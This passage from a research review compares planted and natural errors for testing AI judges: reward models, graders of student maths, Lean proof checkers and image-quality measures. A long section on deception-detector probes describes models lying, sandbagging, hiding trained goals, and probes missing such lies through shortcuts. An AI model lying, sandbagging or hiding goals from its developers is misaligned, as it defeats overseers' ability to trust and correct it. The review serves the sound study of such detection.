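| RewardBench, Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, consists of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Nearly all of the 13-point gain comes from two of its four categories. The largest gain was in Chat Hard, which takes many of its pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which many wrong answers are good answers to a slightly different question. Those wrong answers closely resemble the training corruptions.

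The Safety gain needs another explanation, because the training questions were about reasoning. Training the same model on maths answers alone also raised its Safety score, from 69.2 to 79.4. Part of the gain probably comes from practice at judging, regardless of the type of corruption used.

MT-Bench and HelpSteer2 are better tests of natural failures, since both contain ordinary model answers that people compared or scored. The gains were 1.1 points on MT-Bench and 5.5 on HelpSteer2. MT-Bench may have had little room for improvement, because people disagree about many of its pairs and GPT-4 scored only 79.1.

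### Comparisons with natural training pairs

Wang and colleagues also trained the judge on human-rated pairs of natural answers from the HelpSteer2 training set. After one round, this judge scored 85.6 on RewardBench, compared with 83.5 for the one trained on altered questions. After further rounds, the judge trained on altered questions scored higher, at 88.3 compared with 87.0. Training on the human-rated pairs gave better results for Reasoning (85.1 against 81.0), while training on the altered questions gave better results for Chat Hard (84.2 against 77.2). The best of five mixtures of the two kinds of data scored 85.8 after one round, only 0.2 points more than the human-rated pairs alone.

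They also tried a third source, a model's own wrong answers to school maths problems, which are natural failures that an answer key can label. After one round, these wrong answers raised Reasoning to 83.0, slightly more than altered questions did (81.6), but left Chat Hard at 58.8, whereas altered questions raised it to 70.6.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning to train a judge on 17,000 altered-question pairs and 5,000 pairs in which the worse answer was a model's own failed attempt at a maths problem. They rewarded the judge for correct verdicts. Their 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 85.4 to 93.3 on RewardBench and from 65.7 to 72.9 on pairs of natural right and wrong answers to benchmark questions, with the largest rise in maths (73.1 to 86.0). Its agreement with chatbot users' votes barely changed, from 65.9 to 66.3.

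The judge therefore became better at finding natural errors in questions with a checkable answer, but not at predicting which answer people would prefer. The training also included natural maths errors, so these scores don't show how well training on the altered questions alone would have worked.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses the shortcut problem with Crome, a reward model trained on ordinary preference data and on answers that a model has made better or worse on one attribute. Crome also trains on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Neither answer addresses the question, so a judge that scores one higher must be responding to something irrelevant, such as style.

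### The RewardBench 2 ablation

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison of planted and natural errors in chat answers. Each question in the benchmark's Factuality part has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so a judge that guesses is right 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers were ordinary answers that happened to be wrong, and others came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors.

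Malik and colleagues then built versions of the test with only natural errors, only prompted errors, or both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. They infer that reward models are good at noticing prompted errors, though they give no figure for the difference.

The labels could bias this comparison in either direction. GPT-4o labeled the answers accurate or inaccurate, and a question was kept only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the answer labeled accurate as the most accurate. This check removed about 30% of the questions. It would tend to remove natural errors that strong models overlook, which makes the remaining ones too easy. But if both models wrongly called an ordinary answer inaccurate, a reward model that scored it correctly would be marked wrong. This second risk is smaller for prompted errors, because the instruction gives an independent reason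 to expect an error.

Malik and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation above 0.85 between scores on the different ways of combining answers. Their wording leaves open whether this figure compares the natural and prompted versions, or only sets where the four answers to a question came from one model with sets where they came from several. If it covers the natural and prompted versions, it suggests that planted errors make judges look too accurate but leave their ranking roughly right.

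Even if it does cover them, a correlation of 0.85 still allows many ranking mistakes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen judges would rank in the same order on both tests about 82% of the time. Judges with similar scores would switch order more often.

The researchers kept both kinds of error because using only natural ones would have left too few questions. The published set has 213 natural cases and 269 prompted ones. A judge that is right on 70% of the natural cases and 90% of the prompted ones would score 81% overall, so measuring performance on natural errors requires scoring the two groups separately.

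### Planted errors that choose the wrong judge

RewardBench 2 also has a part called Focus, in which the wrong answers respond to altered versions of the user's question. For example, one user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss the bomb's effects on the environment, international relations and public opinion. Malik and colleagues list 21 top judges, 17 of which score above 90% on Focus.

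A high Focus score is weak evidence of other skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference datasets, using the same starting models for both. Tulu has 270,000 pairs of model answers that GPT-4o compared, and Skywork has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows the best result for each combination.

| Starting model | Focus, Tulu data (%) | Focus, Skywork data (%) | Factuality, Tulu data (%) | Factuality, Skywork data (%) |
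|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 71.3 | 93.7 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.3 | 89.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.5 | 86.3 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 76.0 | 83.4 | 69.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 76.2 | 92.3 | 75.4 | 62.5 |

For all five starting models, the judge trained on Skywork scores higher on Focus, while the judge trained on Tulu scores higher on Factuality. On the benchmark's maths questions, whose wrong answers are all natural, the Tulu judge scores higher for three of the models and the Skywork judge for two.

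Factuality contains both planted and natural errors, so the difference between them doesn't fully explain the reversal. Detecting an off-topic answer and detecting a false one are also different skills. The 0.85 correlation comes only from tests of factual errors, so it isn't evidence that planted errors testing one skill predict natural failures that require another.

The top 21 judges show the same thing. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest maths score (89.8%) and the lowest Focus score (80.5%) among them, and the Spearman rank correlation between maths and Focus scores is about −0.1. That figure is probably too low, because a judge that is weak on one part can reach the top 21 only by being strong on others.

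### Real students and imitation students

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges mark students' work as well as they do solutions written by models. They collected 224 handwritten exam solutions from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and converted them to text. For comparison, they had weak, medium and strong language models write 224 solutions to the same problems in the role of a student. Experts marked both sets in the same way.

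The models made their own mistakes in these synthetic solutions while imitating students, whereas most synthetic solutions in this literature have particular errors planted in them. The experiment therefore compares model authors with human authors, and it matters most to people who test a judge on model-written work and then use it on human work.

| Judge | Squared error, synthetic | Squared error, students | Off by 2+ marks, synthetic (%) | Off by 2+ marks, students (%) |
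|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4 | 48.7 |

For three of the four judges, the average squared difference from the expert's mark roughly doubled on students' work. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, did poorly on both sets. Vague marking rules don't explain the errors, because a second person who re-marked 50 student solutions gave the same mark for 82% of them and was never off by two or more marks.

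The synthetic solutions predict the judges' ranking fairly well. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus swap places, and their scores are close on both sets.

Mao and colleagues suggest that models make more predictable mistakes than students do. They converted the faulty passages into numerical representations of their meaning and found that the models' errors clustered more tightly than the students'. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well another language model could predict the next step of a faulty solution. The average score was 0.33 for models' errors and 0.11 for students'.

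Both findings fit the explanation, but neither shows that unpredictability causes the marking errors. Errors in converting handwriting to text are another possible cause. The researchers corrected the converted text and removed bad samples, but any remaining conversion errors would affect only the students' solutions.

Simple remedies didn't work. Three alternative prompting methods changed the share of exactly correct marks by less than three percentage points. Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 badly marked solutions in a standard style while keeping their logic, and 89% were still off by two or more marks. Because they chose solutions with large marking errors, a few would probably have improved on a second marking anyway. In the 64 worst disagreements they classified, the judge was often too generous, giving partial credit after a calculation error or overlooking a gap in the logic.

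### One judge on planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on both planted errors and real conversations. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model plant four kinds of error:

- an entity swap, such as telling the user to import numpy instead of pandas
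- an omission, such as a database command that deletes every user because it no longer says "inactive"
- a reversed cause, such as higher interest rates forcing up inflation, where the original said that inflation forced up rates
- a reversed operator, such as proceeding only if the user is *not* an administrator

The judge looked excellent when it saw the original answer beside the damaged one. It preferred the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of error.

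To make the comparison more realistic, the researchers then had a model revise each faulty answer twice, once with a user's feedback about the error and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem and asked the judge which revision was better. They did the same for 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer.

| Model that wrote the revisions | Judge chose the fixed answer, planted errors (%) | Judge chose the fixed answer, real complaints (%) |
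|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9 | 54.0 |

Both the 98% (approximate) and 54.6% figures are for planted errors, so most of the fall between them has nothing to do with natural errors. In the easy test, the two answers are identical except for the error. Two separate revisions differ in many ways, and better formatting or a smoother style can sway the judge. The selected cases are also harder, because the reviser couldn't fix them without help.

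The further drop on real complaints is 21 points for one reviser and 27 for the other. Bad labels may explain part of it. A model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured its agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints.

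Across all the real conversations with revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred the version with feedback 32.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% when only that version had supposedly fixed the problem. For planted errors, the same comparison showed a rise from 27.2% to 54.6%. Either the judge can't detect the real fixes or many of them weren't fixes, and a kappa of 0.24 is too low to rule out the second explanation.

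Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models are poor judges of revisions they would struggle to make themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the planted error unaided, but only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback to fix it. The models that failed to correct their own arithmetic and Sudoku mistakes had a similar weakness. A test of randomly planted errors contains many that the judge could easily have fixed, so it will overstate how useful the judge is on difficult errors.

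### Errors that a proof checker confirms

The labels on planted errors can also be wrong, because a change such as swapping a name in a story doesn't always make the response invalid. Human annotators checked a sample for Don-Yehiya and colleagues and judged 92% of the damaged answers to technical questions invalid, but only 59% of the damaged pieces of creative writing.

Formal mathematics avoids this problem because proofs can be written in Lean, a language that lets a program check them line by line. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) paired correct Lean proofs with faulty ones, using five methods to produce 50 pairs each. For four of the methods, they kept a faulty proof only if it was well-formed Lean code and the checker rejected it. The fifth method replaces the proof with Python code, which needs no such check because it is plainly not a Lean proof.

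Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | One small edit (%) | Real failed proof, misleading comments (%) | Python code (%) | Typical prover mistakes (%) | Long, elaborate proof (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 |
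| CompassJudger-14B | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 |

Which judge performs best depends on the corruption method. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, was perfect on Python code and almost always wrong on long proofs. Of the 13 judges with results for each method, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best on every method except Python code, where six judges did better.

The failed proofs in the third column are the closest to natural failures, because theorem-proving models produced them while trying to solve the problems, although the misleading comments were added afterwards. Across the 13 judges, the SRCC between scores on these proofs and scores on single small edits is about 0.66, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the other three methods. This may be because the small edits start from a proof that a prover wrote, whereas the other methods have a model write the faulty version from scratch.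 With only 50 pairs per method, this evidence is tentative.

The checker guarantees that an error is real, but not that it is typical. Ulusan and colleagues tried to make their errors typical by studying what provers get wrong and inspecting 50 of the pairs by hand.

### How many natural cases a test needs

Natural failures with reliable labels are scarce, so tests that use them are small. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of 200 natural cases. The standard error is

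$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, or about 5.5 points. The judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%.

Now suppose the judge also scored 90% on 2,000 planted cases. That figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so nearly all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the natural cases. An observed gap must be larger than about 5.7 points to be statistically significant, and the true gap must be about 8 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Two hundred natural cases are therefore enough to detect a drop of 20 points, but often too few to detect one of 5. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take more than 1,500 natural cases.

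Choosing between two judges is harder still. Only the cases that exactly one judge gets right help to distinguish them. If there are 30 such cases among the 200, the better judge has to be right on at least 21 of them for the difference to be significant, which is a lead of six percentage points in overall accuracy.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. The 224 student solutions in RealMath-Eval answer only 14 problems, and a judge that misapplies one marking scheme may mark all 16 solutions to that problem wrongly. If errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.1, the 224 solutions provide about as much information as 90 independent ones, and the interval around 80% widens to about ±8 percentage points. A set of 200 labeled natural failures is therefore more informative if each comes from a different question than if many are answers to the same few questions.

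## Detectors of deception trained on staged examples

Researchers have few natural errors with reliable labels for chat answers, and hardly any for some kinds of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mainly covers strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. For example, a model might hide a goal from its developers or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). The answer may look ordinary, and nobody can call it deceptive without knowing what the model believed. Researchers therefore stage the deception and train a detector on the staged cases.

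### Staging a motive

The simplest way to stage deception is to tell a model to lie. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) made training pairs from 306 true facts. In one pair, both replies consist of the unfinished sentence "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) differs, describing the assistant as honest in one case and deceptive in the other.

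A staged example resembles a synthetic corruption because whoever staged it knows its label. But these two replies are identical, unlike a blurred photograph and its sharper original. The researchers have staged a motive, so a detector has to examine the model's internals to find any difference.

Staged flattery does change the text. In another of Bajwa and Poesio's examples, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or says that it is in Kyrgyzstan. A detector could do well on such pairs by flagging all agreement, so 29% of the honest examples show the model agreeing with a user who is right.

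Staged examples are usually off-policy, meaning that a person or another model wrote them, or a prompt told the monitored model what to do. On-policy examples come from the monitored model's normal behavior. Many papers use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything the monitored model wrote, even when it was told to lie.

### Linear probes and AUROC

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. If $h$ is the list at one layer, the probe computes

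$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, 3 and 0.5, with weights 1 and −2 and $b = -1$. The sum would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. Researchers often score a whole reply by averaging over its tokens.

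The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every lie scores below every honest answer. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

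### The probe trained on instructed pairs

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reported the best-known positive result, using a method that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. They trained a probe on true statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain why the method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the..." isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model.

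This simple training carried over to more realistic scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has acted on an inside tip and must report to its boss. In another, it underperforms on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as these.

The original paper also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the method scores whole replies. When they corrected this, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

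If only one answer in a thousand is a lie, about one in eleven flags is correct for a detector with 96% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. With 73.2% recall, about one in fifteen is correct. Cooney and colleagues set the 1% rate using answers to ordinary requests, and false alarms may be more common elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model that was playing a Boeing spokesperson and had instructions allowing it to leave out damaging facts.

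### Tests on varied lies

Natarajan and colleagues retrained this probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of lies. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It was highest where a prompt explicitly told the model to lie. It was 0.518 on sandbagging, which is close to chance.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the subject matter of the training facts explained 2.5%. Staging a different motive for deception can therefore improve a probe much more than adding facts on other subjects. Average performance rose to 0.797 when they chose the best of 16 deception-specific instructions for each test set, but they used the test labels to choose. A single probe selected on separate data averaged only 0.721.

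Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers a wider range of lies. Cooney and colleagues report that two families of detector, including Goldowsky-Dill's, had near-chance accuracy on it in many settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four parts of the benchmark using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROC for a linear probe trained on other data and for one trained on half of the test set. Each cell lists the result for an early layer, then a later one.

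| What the model lies about | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is, say, a human or an AI (told to convince the user) | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender (trained to keep it secret) | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

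The transferred probe averages 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, but in the last row it consistently gives the lies lower scores than the honest answers. This may be because denying dangerous knowledge is much like an ordinary refusal, which a model is trained to give.

The second column shows that the activations contain something that separates the two classes, but it may not be deception, because a probe trained and tested on one set can use any quirk of that set. The probes in that column also read a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. A transferred probe that read the same question averaged 0.41, no better than the other transferred probes.

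Some of the labels are doubtful too, because the answer key may be wrong, and a model that disagrees with a wrong key isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and it flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct.

### What an instruction to lie teaches by accident

When a prompt tells a model to lie, the model is following an instruction by lying. It may also represent the lie internally as breaking a rule, because models learn in training to be honest. A probe trained on staged lies can therefore learn to detect obedience or rule-breaking instead of deception.

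von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for such shortcuts. In one test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]" is wrong but follows it. In another, the model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The researchers first scored the persona's false answers against true answers that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. They then placed both answers under the persona's prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away the label. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

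| Training data | Persona test, different prompts | Persona test, same prompt | Square-brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
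| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instructed-pair probe does worse than chance when both answers share a prompt, so much of its earlier success came from differences between the prompts. On the square-brackets test, all four earlier probes in the table score the correct answer as more dishonest, because that answer violates the instructions.

von Klinski and colleagues' own probe learned from simple true and false statements, plus questions for which the prompt ordered a wrong answer. Those extra examples separate falsehood from disobedience. A perfect score on the square-brackets test was therefore to be expected, but the training contained no personas, and the probe did best there too. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all of the group's shortcut tests and still scored 0.171 on personas sharing a prompt.

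The persona results also depend on the researchers' definition of a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe whose outputs match the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this definition, though it might be tracking what the model "believes" while playing that role.

### Lies without an instruction

In real use nobody tells the model to lie. Researchers lack confirmed natural cases, so they build test sets in which a lie would help the model but it isn't told to lie. Models lie much less often without instructions to do so. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases when it had only an incentive and 87.50% when it was instructed to lie, in a low-trust setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 53.12% to 85.94%. The instructed prompts also included worked examples of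 deception, which may account for some of the rise. At a rate of 9.38%, collecting 200 lies takes more than 2,100 attempts.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt gave the model a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, and others only gave it a reason to deceive.

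| Probe trained on | AUROC on instructed lies | AUROC on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on instructed lies lost 0.063 on spontaneous ones, while the probe trained on spontaneous lies lost almost nothing on instructed ones. This difference couldn't have been found by testing on instructed lies alone, since both probes are nearly perfect there. The 0.918 is also slightly inflated, because it comes from the training tokens that worked best on spontaneous lies.

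Finer distinctions transferred poorly from instructed to spontaneous lies. A probe trained on instructed examples to tell invention from omission correctly identified 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions. All these results come from one model. Another language model labelled the spontaneous lies, and its labels matched a human rater's on 82% to 85% of a sample.

As a third source of lies, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One was trained to act on the belief that the user is female. It uses feminine endings when it translates her sentences into French, but says it has no information about her gender. The researchers kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

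| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

These figures are medians, and accuracy means balanced accuracy. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times in four, but its classifications are hardly better than guesses. The loss therefore comes partly from a misplaced threshold, which honest answers from the new setting could help correct, and partly from a weaker ability to separate lies from honest answers.

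The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues *prompted* a model to keep the gender secret, so it detects this style of lie poorly whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model caused that probe's drop.

### Broader training data

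Detectors may need training data that cover the situations where they will be used. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that false alarms could rise to impractical levels when a detector was trained on one dataset and used on another.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, tried to cover much more, using 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Most take an existing honest or dishonest answer and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". "No" is a lie after an honest answer and the truth after a dishonest one, so neither the first answer nor the last word is enough to determine the label. Nearly all the text was off-policy for the models being probed.

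The probes also detected lies that no prompt had requested. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and the same model will sometimes answer the same question truthfully. On 90 such questions, AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. This is about as close to a natural failure as the field has tested, since the researchers staged neither the motive nor the answer. However, they made the test easier by keeping only answers that another model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

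They also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for a model trained to sandbag in mathematics. Training on off-policy text evidently doesn't rule out transfer. But the probe's median AUROC was 0.908, while measuring how strongly each model leaned towards "No" when asked whether it had been truthful gave a median of 0.913.

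Hollinsworth and colleagues also used more elaborate probes than Cooney and colleagues did, so the better results can't be attributed to the variety of the data alone. But on a separate test, in which agents secretly pursued a second task, performance rose with more training data and was still rising when the training set reached its full size.

### How good a substitute an incentive is

Removing the instruction removes one obvious shortcut, but it doesn't establish that the model is trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, so it was apparently writing fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an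 AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini would label its answers as lies, but the prompt may have convinced it. In the MASK scenes, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to state its real identity.

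A model may also give a false answer out of habit learned in training, without intending to deceive. To distinguish this from deception, researchers would need to vary what the listener knows or what the model stands to gain, and see whether the false answer changes accordingly. Few test sets do this. The political falsehoods avoid the problem of role-play, but they still have this one, because a model can repeat an official position without trying to mislead anyone.

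Incentive-based tests are therefore a reasonable substitute if the aim is to catch false statements that a model has the knowledge to avoid, but a weak one for strategic deception. A high score shows that a detector works even when the model isn't explicitly told to lie, but the detector may still depend on the model role-playing or answering by reflex. A low score is weaker evidence against a detector than it appears, because one that detects genuine scheming might correctly ignore role-played falsehoods.

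More test cases of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Cooney and colleagues point out that to label an answer as a lie, someone must first establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test sets therefore leave out any lies that current methods can't expose, and measured performance may be too high as a result.

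## What happens when outputs are optimised against the judge

The tests in earlier sections mostly used outputs collected without looking at the judge's scores. But developers often use a judge to optimise outputs. They may generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection, or train the generator to produce answers that score higher. Both methods favour outputs that the judge overrates, even if such outputs are rare.

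Suppose 99% of a model's answers have true quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge scores them all correctly. The other 1% have a flaw that no training corruption covered, such as a convincing reference to a source that doesn't exist. Their true quality is 0, but the judge gives them 1. On randomly chosen answers, the judge's scores have an SRCC of about 0.94 with true quality.

With $n$ candidates, the chance that at least one is flawed is $1 - 0.99^n$, in which case a flawed answer always wins. If none is flawed, the best answer has an average quality of $n/(n+1)$.

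| Candidates | Chance of choosing a flawed answer | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.996 | 0.362 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

True quality peaks at nine or ten candidates and then collapses, but the judge's score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would think quality was still improving.

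### Searching for images that expose a judge

In image research, *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) uses this kind of search to find errors in two judges by testing them against each other. It introduces the idea with two rules for measuring the contrast of a bright square on a darker background. One rule takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. A square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 110 on a background of 100 both have a difference of 10, but their ratios are 1.0 and 0.1. If people see clearly different contrast in the two, the difference rule is wrong.

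In a test on photographs, researchers compared mean squared error, the pixel measure behind PSNR, with SSIM. They added noise to a picture, then adjusted its pixels step by step to make two versions with the same mean squared error. One had the highest SSIM they could reach and the other had the lowest. They then held SSIM constant while minimising and maximising mean squared error, and asked people to choose the better image in each pair.

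Five people, including one of the researchers, compared 200 such pairs. At low noise levels they could only guess. At higher levels, they distinguished the pairs with equal mean squared error much more easily than those with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better judge, though both had visible failures. A pair that looks different is strong evidence against a judge. Because the search can stop before it reaches the most extreme images, finding a pair that looks equal gives the judge only weak support.

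Ma, Wu and colleagues extended the method to many judges in *Group MAD Competition* (gMAD) and replaced the pixel adjustments with a search through a fixed pool of images. One judge is the defender, and gMAD collects images that this judge scores about equally. Each of the other judges, as an attacker, picks the two images in that group that it scores furthest apart. People then compare the two. The procedure repeats at several quality levels and with every judge as defender. With 16 judges and six levels, that makes 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs, regardless of the size of the pool.

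The pool held 94,880 distorted copies of 4,744 pictures. Judges trained on human ratings of LIVE images, including BRISQUE and DIIVINE, generally did badly. NIQE, which learns only from clean pictures, was among the best blind judges. All four distortion types in the pool also appear in LIVE, so unfamiliar distortions can't explain the poor results. LIVE has only 29 original images, and Ma and colleagues suspect that the training images were too few to represent real pictures.

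Researchers still use gMAD to check judges that do well on standard collections. *Image Quality Assessment* (2022) counts a judge as overfitted if it scores well on those collections but badly in gMAD, and *SHAMISA* (2026) uses gMAD as a diagnostic. Judges trained on corruptions can also do well in gMAD, as did the network that Wang and colleagues trained on synthetic distortions and adapted to real photographs, without human ratings.

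### Training on the failures

*Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (Wang and Ma, 2020) used the failures as training data. Wang and Ma started with a small network trained on synthetic distortions. They compared it with nine full-reference measures on 100,000 distorted images to select image pairs, which 15 people then rated. Wang and Ma fine-tuned the network on these pairs and its earlier training data, then searched for new failures.

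| SRCC on | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly found gMAD images | 0.633 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| KonIQ-10k photographs | 0.403 | 0.523 | 0.533 |
| SPAQ photographs | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.633 |

Each figure in the first row comes from a new set of images. All of the gain in that row came in the first round. The score fell slightly after the second, and Wang and Ma suspect that the network had begun to overfit.

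The gains on photographs are encouraging because all the new training images had synthetic distortions, but their cause is uncertain. On familiar synthetic collections, Wang and Ma found that extra training on the old data alone accounted for most of the improvement. They don't report the same control for photographs. Even after two rounds, the network only matched NIQE on KonIQ-10k and remained below it on SPAQ.

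### Overoptimisation of reward models

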